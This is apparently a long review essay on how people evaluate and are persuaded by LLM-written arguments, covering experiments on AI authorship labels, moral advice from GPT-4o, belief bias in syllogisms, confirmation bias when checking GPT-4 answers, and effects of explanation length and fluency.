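Other experiments have measured persuasion instead of ratings of logic. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not reduce this. The pattern was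 similar regardless of participants' political party, age, education or knowledge of the policy.

de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied informal debates between people and LLMs. The models changed the beliefs of both their opponents and the audience, but people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. Suspicion is difficult to interpret as a cause. A reader may become critical after suspecting an AI, or may suspect an AI because the argument already seems odd.

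Studies by Tomaino point the other way: people argue back less against an AI and are persuaded more. Someone who isn't thinking of objections is less likely to find a flaw, so this could make fallacies more effective, though it would also make sound arguments more effective.

Most of these results are compatible. Nahar et al. and Gallegos et al. both found that an AI label made little difference compared with no label. The human label had a large effect when people rated the logic of anonymous comments, which is a different task from forming an opinion on a policy after reading a message from a supposed expert. How people rate an argument's logic can easily differ from how much it persuades them, as it did when emotional language made fallacies harder to name but barely more convincing.

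Tomaino's findings and those of de Wynter and Yuan are harder to reconcile. People might privately criticize an AI's arguments but not bother to answer them, since there is nobody to win over, though that would not explain why Tomaino also found more persuasion. The setting may matter, because a debate encourages people to look for weaknesses more than an ordinary chat does.

### Distrust and discrimination

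Even if an AI label makes people more critical, it may not make them better at judging arguments. Ada, the imaginary reader from the discussion of signal detection, accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Suppose an AI label makes her more suspicious of all arguments and raises her criterion by half a standard deviation. She will accept about 63% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. She now accepts a third fewer unsound arguments, but her d′ is still 0.59. If the label had made her read more carefully instead, she might still accept 80% of sound arguments but only 40% of unsound ones, which would raise her d′ to 1.09.

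General suspicion is worth having only if bad arguments are common. Among 50 sound and 50 unsound arguments, Ada's suspicion would make her reject 10 bad ones she would otherwise have accepted, but also about 8 good ones. Among 90 sound and 10 unsound arguments, it would make her reject only 2 more bad ones and about 15 more good ones.

An experiment that measures only how much people change their minds, or how critical they are overall, can't distinguish general distrust from a better ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Gallegos and colleagues did not compare sound messages with unsound ones, so a weaker effect under the AI label would have been evidence of distrust at most. Nahar and colleagues' design can separate the two, and in their data the AI label produced neither. The human label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, because they accepted more bad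 reasoning but no more good reasoning.

Teaching people how LLMs work might help readers more than an AI label. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI persuasion had less effect on participants after they played the part of a model being trained. They also saw an ethically presented hotel recommendation as more truthful and socially responsible, which suggests that they could still tell acceptable persuasion from manipulation and weren't simply rejecting whatever an AI recommended. But judging whether a recommendation is honest is different from finding a flaw in an argument, because an honest recommendation can still be badly reasoned.

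## Do better reasons persuade more on moral and philosophical questions?

Most moral questions have no agreed answer, but researchers can still test the effect of reasons by changing them while keeping the recommendation the same. Two teams have done this with AI advice, and both found that adding reasons did not make a recommendation significantly more persuasive. One team also tried absurd reasons, which did not persuade people.

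### Deferring to an adviser and accepting its reasons

Someone who changes their mind after reading advice may have accepted the reasons, or may have taken the adviser's word for it, which philosophers call deference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. Most people who believe that there are more than four phases of matter believe it because a physicist said so. But if a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on your flat, paved route to work, you can see for yourself that it is the wrong bike. People can also give some weight to the adviser's opinion and some to the reasons.

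A person who always defers to an adviser will be right only as often as the adviser is, but someone who weighs the reasons can reject a bad argument from a trusted adviser or accept a good one from a liar. Many philosophers also object to deference on moral questions in particular. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so, and believing it for that reason gives no understanding of why it might be wrong.

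Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference. They checked whether advice persuaded more when people thought highly of the adviser, and whether a recommendation without reasons persuaded as well as one with reasons.

### Does the adviser matter?

In their first experiment, 189 adults in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover you could get $300 for it online. After each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice, which always favored the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the altruistic one).

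People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but his advice was not significantly more persuasive. They did not answer the dilemmas before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show whether both kinds of advice changed their answers or only one did.

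In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after reading advice about it. Each person got either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. After their first answer, they tried out a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed either to be very useful or to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who don't do their share, it recommended choosing an anthem for the project and holding daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants then returned to their dilemma and read GPT-4o's advice from the first experiment, which the researchers presented as AdviceAI's.

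After asking two questions of their own, people rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the version they tried had no detectable effect on how far they followed the final advice. The researchers' statistical model implies that selfish advice moved people by about 18 points whichever version they had tried. Altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

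Jones and colleagues similarly found that an adviser's record made no difference to students who never learned the right answers. Here, though, people could see for themselves that the adviser was bad. They may have ignored its record because its final advice was coherent and on topic. That would be reasonable if they were weighing the reasons it gave, but they could also have been deferring to any message that looked competent.

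### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The researchers designed the third experiment to separate these explanations. All 663 participants tried the useful version of AdviceAI, which then always recommended the selfish option. The researchers varied only the reasons. When the recommendation came without reasons, they added a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar.

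| Reasons | Content of the advice about the laptop | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The online price is a fair market opportunity, the extra $100 could pay for education or new technology, and your uncle will probably understand. | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | You should sell the laptop for more money. Your uncle has offered $200, and an online platform may offer $300. | 7 points more selfish |
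| Absurd | Laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that selling for more will make you a legend. | 7 points more altruistic |

The figure for good reasons follows from the average change across the first two groups, which was 8.4 points. The difference of about 3 points between those groups was not statistically significant, and the reported results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 points. Good reasons may therefore have added nothing to the recommendation's effect or doubled it.

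Participants did notice the difference in quality. Those who read good reasons agreed more strongly that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation well, and more often reported that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. Ratings alone would have suggested that the quality of the reasons matters a great deal.

Absurd reasons were clearly less persuasive than no reasons. They may also have pushed people in the opposite direction, but this is less certain. The researchers had not predicted it, and no group answered the dilemma twice without any advice, so some of the 7-point change might have happened anyway. If the effect is real, it could be a sensible response, because a reader may infer that an adviser who gives an absurd reason has no better one.

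### Do people only check that advice seems good enough?

Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow the advice unless something is obviously wrong with it. They compare this to how many people use code from a chatbot, checking only that it looks reasonable enough to try.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found a similar result in *Justification optional* (2026). They gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, either with or without a short justification. People did not accept the justified advice more readily. This was also true when they believed that the adviser was human, so the result may have little to do with AI. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a difficult choice. Their earlier study, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), had shown that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but influenced people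 even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and that people underestimated this influence.

Across the four studies in a dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human moral advice had similar effects, and interprets the use of AI advice as a way to save effort. But participants were more likely to revise a decision when they thought the advice was helpful, as one would expect if they were paying attention to its content.

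Landes and colleagues' result has other possible explanations. The "no reasons" advice restated the main reason to sell the laptop online, which is that it would sell for $300 instead of $200. Participants could easily work out the rest of the case themselves, so AdviceAI's longer version may have added little.

The supposedly good reasons may also not have been very strong. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The advice about the laptop recommends making more money but barely addresses the promise to the uncle. Someone who weighed these reasons carefully could rightly decide that they added little to a recommendation without reasons.

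Finally, selfish advice may work partly by giving people permission. A participant who wants the extra $100 but feels guilty about it may find it easier to choose the money once someone else recommends it. The reasons would then hardly matter, though people might still consider them in other dilemmas. A better test would use an unfamiliar dilemma in which the most important consideration is hard to think of, and compare a bare recommendation with reasons that other people had already judged strong.

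Absurd reasons are too easy a test to show whether people can recognise a bad argument when it is well written. Suppose that AdviceAI had instead argued that you owe your uncle nothing because neither of you signed a contract. This argument is poor, since an unwritten promise can create a moral obligation, but it doesn't look strange. It should persuade people as well as a good argument does if they only check that advice seems good enough, but less well if they weigh the reasons. Landes and colleagues did not include an argument of this kind, so their experiment can't show whether readers detect subtle flaws or only nonsense.

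### Counterarguments to a judgment people have already made

The advice in these experiments sometimes agreed with the participant. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had a model always argue against the participant's judgment. They tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 in Japan on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

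At first, 65% of participants thought it was appropriate to sacrifice one person in the switch version of the trolley problem, and 27% in the footbridge version. An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument from five perspectives. The participant read the counterargument aloud. Afterwards, 32.31% reversed their judgment on the switch version and 36.92% on the footbridge version.

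Older adults reversed their judgment more often than younger ones (39% vs. 23% on the switch version, 41% vs. 32% on the footbridge version), but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In a separate analysis, older adults moved significantly further along the answer scale on the switch version. Age may not be the cause, because only 12% of the older group had ever used an LLM, compared with 84% of the younger group, who were students. Among older adults, those who reversed their judgment on the footbridge version scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests.

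People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both versions, as were people with low confidence in their first answer in the switch version. General trust in AI had no significant effect. In the factual experiments too, more confident people were less likely to be swayed by false arguments.

It is unclear how many of the reversals the arguments caused. Answers ran from 1 to 6, and a participant who moved from "somewhat inappropriate" (3) to "somewhat appropriate" (4) counted as having reversed. Some people may waver this much without reading anything, but the experiment had no group that simply answered twice. Some participants may also have taken the counterargument as a correction and deferred to it, because they learned only at the end that the AI had not judged their first answer incorrect. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people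 changed their minds for good reasons.

### Models that argue from opposed moral theories

A model can also argue consistently from one moral theory over many conversations. In deontological theories, some acts are wrong even if they produce the best outcome, whereas in utilitarianism the right act is whichever maximises overall well-being. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles and another utilitarian ones. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions and, after each discussion, judged whether the proposed act was appropriate.

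A person who refuses to harm anyone might be following a rule, or might think that the harm would do no good. To separate these motives, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm produces a better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm brings too little benefit, so both theories reject it. The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability D. They will then reject harm with probability U + (1 − U)D when the theories agree, and (1 − U)D when they conflict. It follows that:

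U = P(reject | theories agree) − P(reject | theories conflict)

D = P(reject | theories conflict) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and five of the ten where they conflict has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table shows their average scores, which appear to be standardised, since some are negative.

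| Model and score | Before | Right after each discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model: deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the score for its own theory by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other theory's score. Two weeks later, at least about three quarters of each increase remained.

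Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments instead of just going along with the model. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. A lasting change also doesn't show that someone has accepted the reasons, because beliefs adopted through deference can last too. Most people still believe what a teacher told them about the planets without having checked it.

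The second experiment assigned 274 Americans to one of the models or to a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. The models shifted people's scores as before, and the deontological model now also lowered utilitarian scores. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not been told to discuss. The researchers estimated that the deontological model, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11, including a ban on private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. The largest effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale. These estimates are less certain than the shifts in moral scores, because they depend on a correlation between people's moral scores and their policy views. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind.

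### Why movement in both directions doesn't show that an argument is bad

In Lyu and colleagues' study, people moved towards whichever theory the model defended, and Tamura and colleagues' counterarguments changed minds on both sides of the trolley problem. These people can't all have been moving towards the truth. But each participant heard only one side, so those who moved away from the truth may have been responding to good reasons rather than tricks.

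Two strictly sound arguments can't have contradictory conclusions, but much of moral argument consists of giving reasons for or against an act. It can be true both that five deaths are worse than one and that it is wrong to use a person as a mere means, and both are relevant to whether you should push a man off a bridge to save five others.

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that diverting the trolley is right. A good argument for diverting it might triple the odds, raising their confidence to 75%. An equally good argument against would cut the odds to a third, lowering their confidence to 25%. A reader who heard both would end up back at 50%. But if researchers showed each argument to a different group, they would find large shifts in both directions even if every reader had responded perfectly.

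Two clever fallacies could produce exactly the same pattern, so it is not evidence of good arguments either.

### Agreement with human and AI justifications

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) measured whether people agreed with moral justifications, not whether the justifications changed their minds. Thirty people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family gave a yes-or-no answer and a reason for each of 60 scenarios. Another 153 people then read a selection of these responses, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the answer and with the reason. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI responses came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one.

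In scenarios without a moral issue, people agreed more with the human responses. In "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma, they agreed more with the AI responses, though this difference was significant only for the newer model. Aharoni and colleagues had also found that people rated an LLM's moral answers above human ones. But Garcia and colleagues' participants agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

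Readers may have agreed with the newer model because it gave the more popular answer, not because it reasoned better about the footbridge. The researchers combined agreement with the answer and agreement with the reason into a single score, and the model endorsed sacrificing someone in personal dilemmas, which most people reject, less often than the human writers did. Consistent with this, readers tended to disagree with responses that contained words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in arguments for a sacrifice, and to agree with those that contained "murder".

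The apparent bias against AI is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign people's beliefs about the author at random. Some participants may have disliked a response first and then guessed that an AI wrote it. When Nahar and colleagues assigned labels at random, an AI label made little difference compared with no label.

Garcia and colleagues then had a model shorten the older model's responses and add typing errors, and showed the edited versions to 77 new people. These participants were worse at guessing the author, and the preference for AI responses in personal dilemmas disappeared. That preference may have depended on the original responses' polish, or the shortening may have removed some of their reasons.

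### Planting flaws in philosophical arguments

None of these studies compares a sound moral argument with a version that contains one subtle mistake. No published experiment appears to have done this with any philosophical argument, although a small study could easily have escaped notice.

The closest study design comes from machine learning. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published papers and adds one or more realistic flaws, such as data leakage, in which information from the test data influences how the model is built. It tests whether AI models can detect these flaws, but human reviewers check the flaws first. Reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the better one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

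Reviewers could check a matched pair of moral arguments in the same way. The two below are invented examples that differ mainly in their first premise.

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Valid | You should keep a promise unless keeping it would cause serious harm or the other person releases you. Selling your uncle the laptop would cause no serious harm, and he has not released you. So you should sell it to him. |
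| Invalid | You may break a promise if keeping it would cause serious harm or the other person releases you. Selling your uncle the laptop would cause no serious harm, and he has not released you. So you should sell it to him. |

The first premise of the invalid version gives two conditions that would justify breaking a promise, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, breaking the promise might also be justified if your uncle lied about why he needed the laptop.

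Reviewers would be especially useful here, because people often say "if" when they mean "only if". A reader who took the premise that way would have a valid argument and be right to accept it. If many reviewers raised this objection, the researchers could add "among other reasons" to the premise, which would rule out that reading but also make the gap easier to see.

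## Do readers judge the reasoning or the conclusion?

A reader's opinion of an argument can depend on whether they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called belief bias, since the 1920s, mostly with short logical arguments. Later experiments examined how people weigh moral reasons and how they judge a language model's answer once they know the model is usually right.

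### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how three categories overlap. Two of the syllogisms, slightly reworded here, share the premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap.

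| | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Valid but unbelievable | So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid but believable | So some addictive things are not cigarettes. |

The first conclusion follows, because if nothing addictive is cheap, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. The second doesn't follow, because the premises would both be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. It is true only because things like alcohol and heroin are also addictive, which the premises don't mention.

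In the first experiment, students read short articles containing the premises. They had to assume that everything in the article was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often participants said yes in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
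| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. The later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. Showing the premises without the article made no significant difference, and the bias toward believable conclusions remained when the instructions stressed logical necessity more.

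The students' explanations suggest that some of them hardly used the premises. In the second experiment, 25 students mentioned both premises when explaining their answer to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them accepted it. Only 5 of the 23 who didn't mention both premises accepted it. However, some students may have made up their explanations after deciding.

Belief rarely overrides logic completely. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people took longer and made more mistakes when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. If people had judged only the conclusion, the conflict should not have slowed them down.

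### Worse reasoning or a lower criterion?

Validity mattered more to the students when they didn't believe the conclusion. In the third experiment, they accepted valid arguments 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones if the conclusion was believable, and 47 points more often if it was unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. The other is that they misunderstand logical necessity, so they may fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove a conclusion nor rule it out.

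Both explanations assume that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. But people may only be readier to accept arguments with believable conclusions, and converting the percentages to d′ doesn't show which is true. In the third experiment, d′ is 0.90 for believable conclusions and 1.63 for unbelievable ones, but the formula assumes that readers' conviction varies equally for valid and invalid arguments. If it varied about 1.6 times as much for valid ones, students could produce all four percentages by lowering their criterion for believable conclusions, with no change in their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

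*The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that Dube and colleagues used confidence ratings and concluded in 2010 that believability only shifts the criterion, meaning how readily people call an argument valid. Critics reanalysed the data and replied that Dube and colleagues' model fitted it poorly and that belief does affect reasoning. Trippas and colleagues found in 2013 that believability consistently shifted the criterion but also affected accuracy under some conditions, such as when people had unlimited time. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) again favoured a shift in criterion as the explanation.

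Readers accept more bad arguments when they like the conclusion. They may be lowering their standard for accepting an argument, or they may be reasoning worse. If they only lower their standard, they could avoid some mistakes by being stricter with arguments they agree with, though they would also reject more good ones. If they reason worse, they need to examine steps they currently skip.

### Evidence and moral reasons

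Belief also affects how people judge evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 that people accept research at face value when its conclusions agree with their beliefs, but criticise its methods when the conclusions disagree. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Evans and colleagues suggested that their own students might have done the same, checking the logic more carefully when they disliked the conclusion.

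In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Opposing reasons changed more minds than supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

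These ratings may not be biased. Someone who cares more about keeping promises than about money will choose to sell the laptop to their uncle at the agreed price, and will also think the promise is the better reason. To separate values from bias, researchers could plant the same invalid step in arguments for and against keeping the promise. If people noticed the invalid step more often in the argument they disagreed with, their values alone could not explain the difference.

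Stanley and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Tamura and colleagues, whose participants reversed about a third of their judgments after reading ChatGPT's counterarguments. But moral judgments can also change without any argument. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas three times. Those who changed their judgment the second time were more likely than others to change it again the third time. Participants attributed only a small share of all changes to further thought or discussion.

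*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2020), a later study of social and political issues, again found that people preferred reasons for their own side. This preference remained even after accounting for people's prior knowledge and how new the reasons were to them. Many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading reasons for both sides.

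Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves people of all views in the same direction and by about the same amount, so it doesn't usually drive opponents further apart. A reader can underrate an opposing argument and still move slightly towards its conclusion.

The studies of AI moral arguments by Tamura and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues can't show whether prior agreement has the same effect on ratings of a model's reasons. Tamura and colleagues used only opposing arguments, and Garcia and colleagues didn't score the reasons separately.

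### When the belief comes from a model

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no opinion to defend. But if they know the model is usually right, its answer can become the belief that biases them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before the chat. Participants were not allowed to search the web, but all of them received advice on questioning the model, such as restarting the conversation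 to see whether it contradicted itself.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always choosing GPT-3.5's original answer. But they moved towards that answer less when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken an undecided person to about 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% in a wrong one.

Of the 192 people, 72 correctly answered the question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the chat, so the participant may have followed it. In 40 others, the participant got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself, pieced together useful information, or both. Careful questioning therefore seems to have worked for about a fifth of participants. It might work less often with a newer model that contradicts itself less.

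Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who had read them moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer. They were also more often right when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. However, their final probabilities were less accurate on average, perhaps because confidently deferring to a model improves average accuracy when the model is right three times out of four.

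The study also tested the effect of offering a bonus that did not depend on participants answering correctly. Half of them learned that they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions by imitating how they questioned it. The offer had no significant effect on their answers or confidence. Nobody earned the bonus, though imitating one participant raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 84.9%, short of the required 85%.

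### Researching the model's answer

The second study gave people much better conditions for finding mistakes. For each of 48 questions on similar subjects, 106 British freelancers read an answer and explanation by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers recorded their screens and were not allowed to use other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching.

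Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any part of the explanation may have made people more confident in the whole answer.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants chose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 also explained the opening phrase, which was identical in both, and included it in its list of things to check. Someone who confirmed that GPT-4 had translated the opening correctly might trust its answer more, but would have learned almost nothing about which translation was right.

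Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that web pages on difficult questions may contain the same misconception that produced GPT-4's wrong answer, in which case even an unbiased researcher would become more confident in that answer. A better test would compare people researching the same questions with and without first seeing GPT-4's wrong answer.

The study included ten people who used only the web, but they were not part of the randomised experiment. They averaged 73%, compared with 74% for people who saw GPT-4's answers and 73% for those who also received its list. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, as one would expect if most of them usually followed those answers.

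The lists may have failed partly because they were poor. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. Among the first 67 participants, people with a list did slightly worse than people without one (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, who were offered $15 for each correct answer, the difference disappeared, but confidence in wrong answers still grew. The researchers also changed the instructions and did not assign people to the two rounds at random, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of money.

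### Knowing when to ignore the model

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone, on both factual questions and reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see whether people did better because they questioned the model well.

On the factual questions, people sent more messages when they ended up with the wrong answer (5.6 on average) than the right one (4.5). The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment (5.8 against 3.6). On reading comprehension, there was no significant difference.

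The researchers suggest that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including 10 that the model gets wrong. If the person used their own answers for those 20 and the model's for the other 80, they would get 85 right without evaluating any arguments. Their advantage over the model would shrink if a better model made fewer mistakes on the questions they knew.

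Conversation length is only indirect evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors.

### When it is rational to distrust an argument

Readers are sometimes right to reject an argument because of its conclusion. The premises of a valid argument, taken together, can't be more probable than its conclusion. Someone who is almost certain that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust can therefore reject a valid argument that silicon is, without knowing which premise is false.

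How much a reader should trust an argument after finding no flaw in it also depends on how plausible the conclusion seemed beforehand. Suppose readers find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments, but also miss the flaw in 20% of unsound ones. If the conclusion seems so unlikely that they first give the argument a 1% chance of being sound, finding no flaw should raise that to only about 5%. If they had started at 50%, it should rise to about 83%.

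This defence doesn't excuse the students in Evans and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't justify accepting a bad argument for a believable conclusion. The students had to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Half of the arguments with believable conclusions were valid, as were half of those with unbelievable ones, so believability was no guide to validity.

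The initial belief also needs a good basis. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were often wrong even when they felt sure, so many of them would have had no good reason to dismiss an opposing argument. On moral questions, a conclusion can seem absurd only because few people in a society accept it. A slaveholder who found abolition unthinkable could have dismissed every argument for it on the same grounds.

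Finally, distrusting an opposing argument can at most justify ignoring it, not treating it as evidence for one's own side. Someone who reads arguments for both sides may reasonably become more confident if their own side's arguments really are better, but not just because they found a way to dismiss the opposing ones.

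## Do length, fluency and training for approval hide errors?

Readers who have no firm view of a conclusion and cannot check the premises may still react to features of the text such as its length, fluency and expert tone. If developers train a model on the approval of such readers, they may unintentionally make its errors harder to spot.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people trust a model's answers more. Each of the 179 American participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

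The researchers told the models to write explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of confidence in it. The researchers also varied whether the wording expressed high, moderate or low confidence.

People trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones, participants had given the right answer the higher probability in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would score 50%, and Ada, the imaginary reader from the discussion of signal detection, would score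 66%. In signal detection terms, longer explanations increased acceptance bias and left discrimination roughly unchanged, close to zero.

The design probably lowered these scores somewhat. The researchers assigned the phrases "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of how likely the model was to be right, and these phrases strongly affected participants' estimates. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59% or 60%, still far below the 75% to 78% that the models' internal probabilities achieved on the same measure. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

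A longer explanation gives readers more steps in which to find a mistake, but this is a reason to trust it more only if they can recognise mistakes. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Psychologists had studied a similar effect long before, using arguments written by people. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) explains that people who rely on simple rules may assume that a long message is more likely to be right. It cites a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which students who seemed to follow such rules agreed more with a proposal when given nine arguments for it than when given three. Petty and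 Cacioppo also varied the quality of the arguments, and among students whom the proposal would affect, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were strong.

It is usually easier to find nine good reasons for a true claim than for a false one, so counting arguments is a reasonable shortcut for judging a claim when the writer had to find each one. The shortcut is much less reasonable with a language model, which can produce nine plausible reasons for almost anything in a few seconds.

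### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily someone reads and understands a text. People notice that a statement was easy to take in, but they don't always know why. They may think it was easy because they had heard it before or because it fits what they know, and either would be a reason to believe it. If it was easy only because the typeface was clear or the sentence was well built, they will trust the statement more than they should.

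In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people simple claims, such as that Osorno is a city in Chile, in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the legible claims true slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, people rated statements as truer if they had seen them in an earlier session. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people considered the saying "woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "woes unite enemies", though the two mean the same. The rhyme mattered less when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the content.

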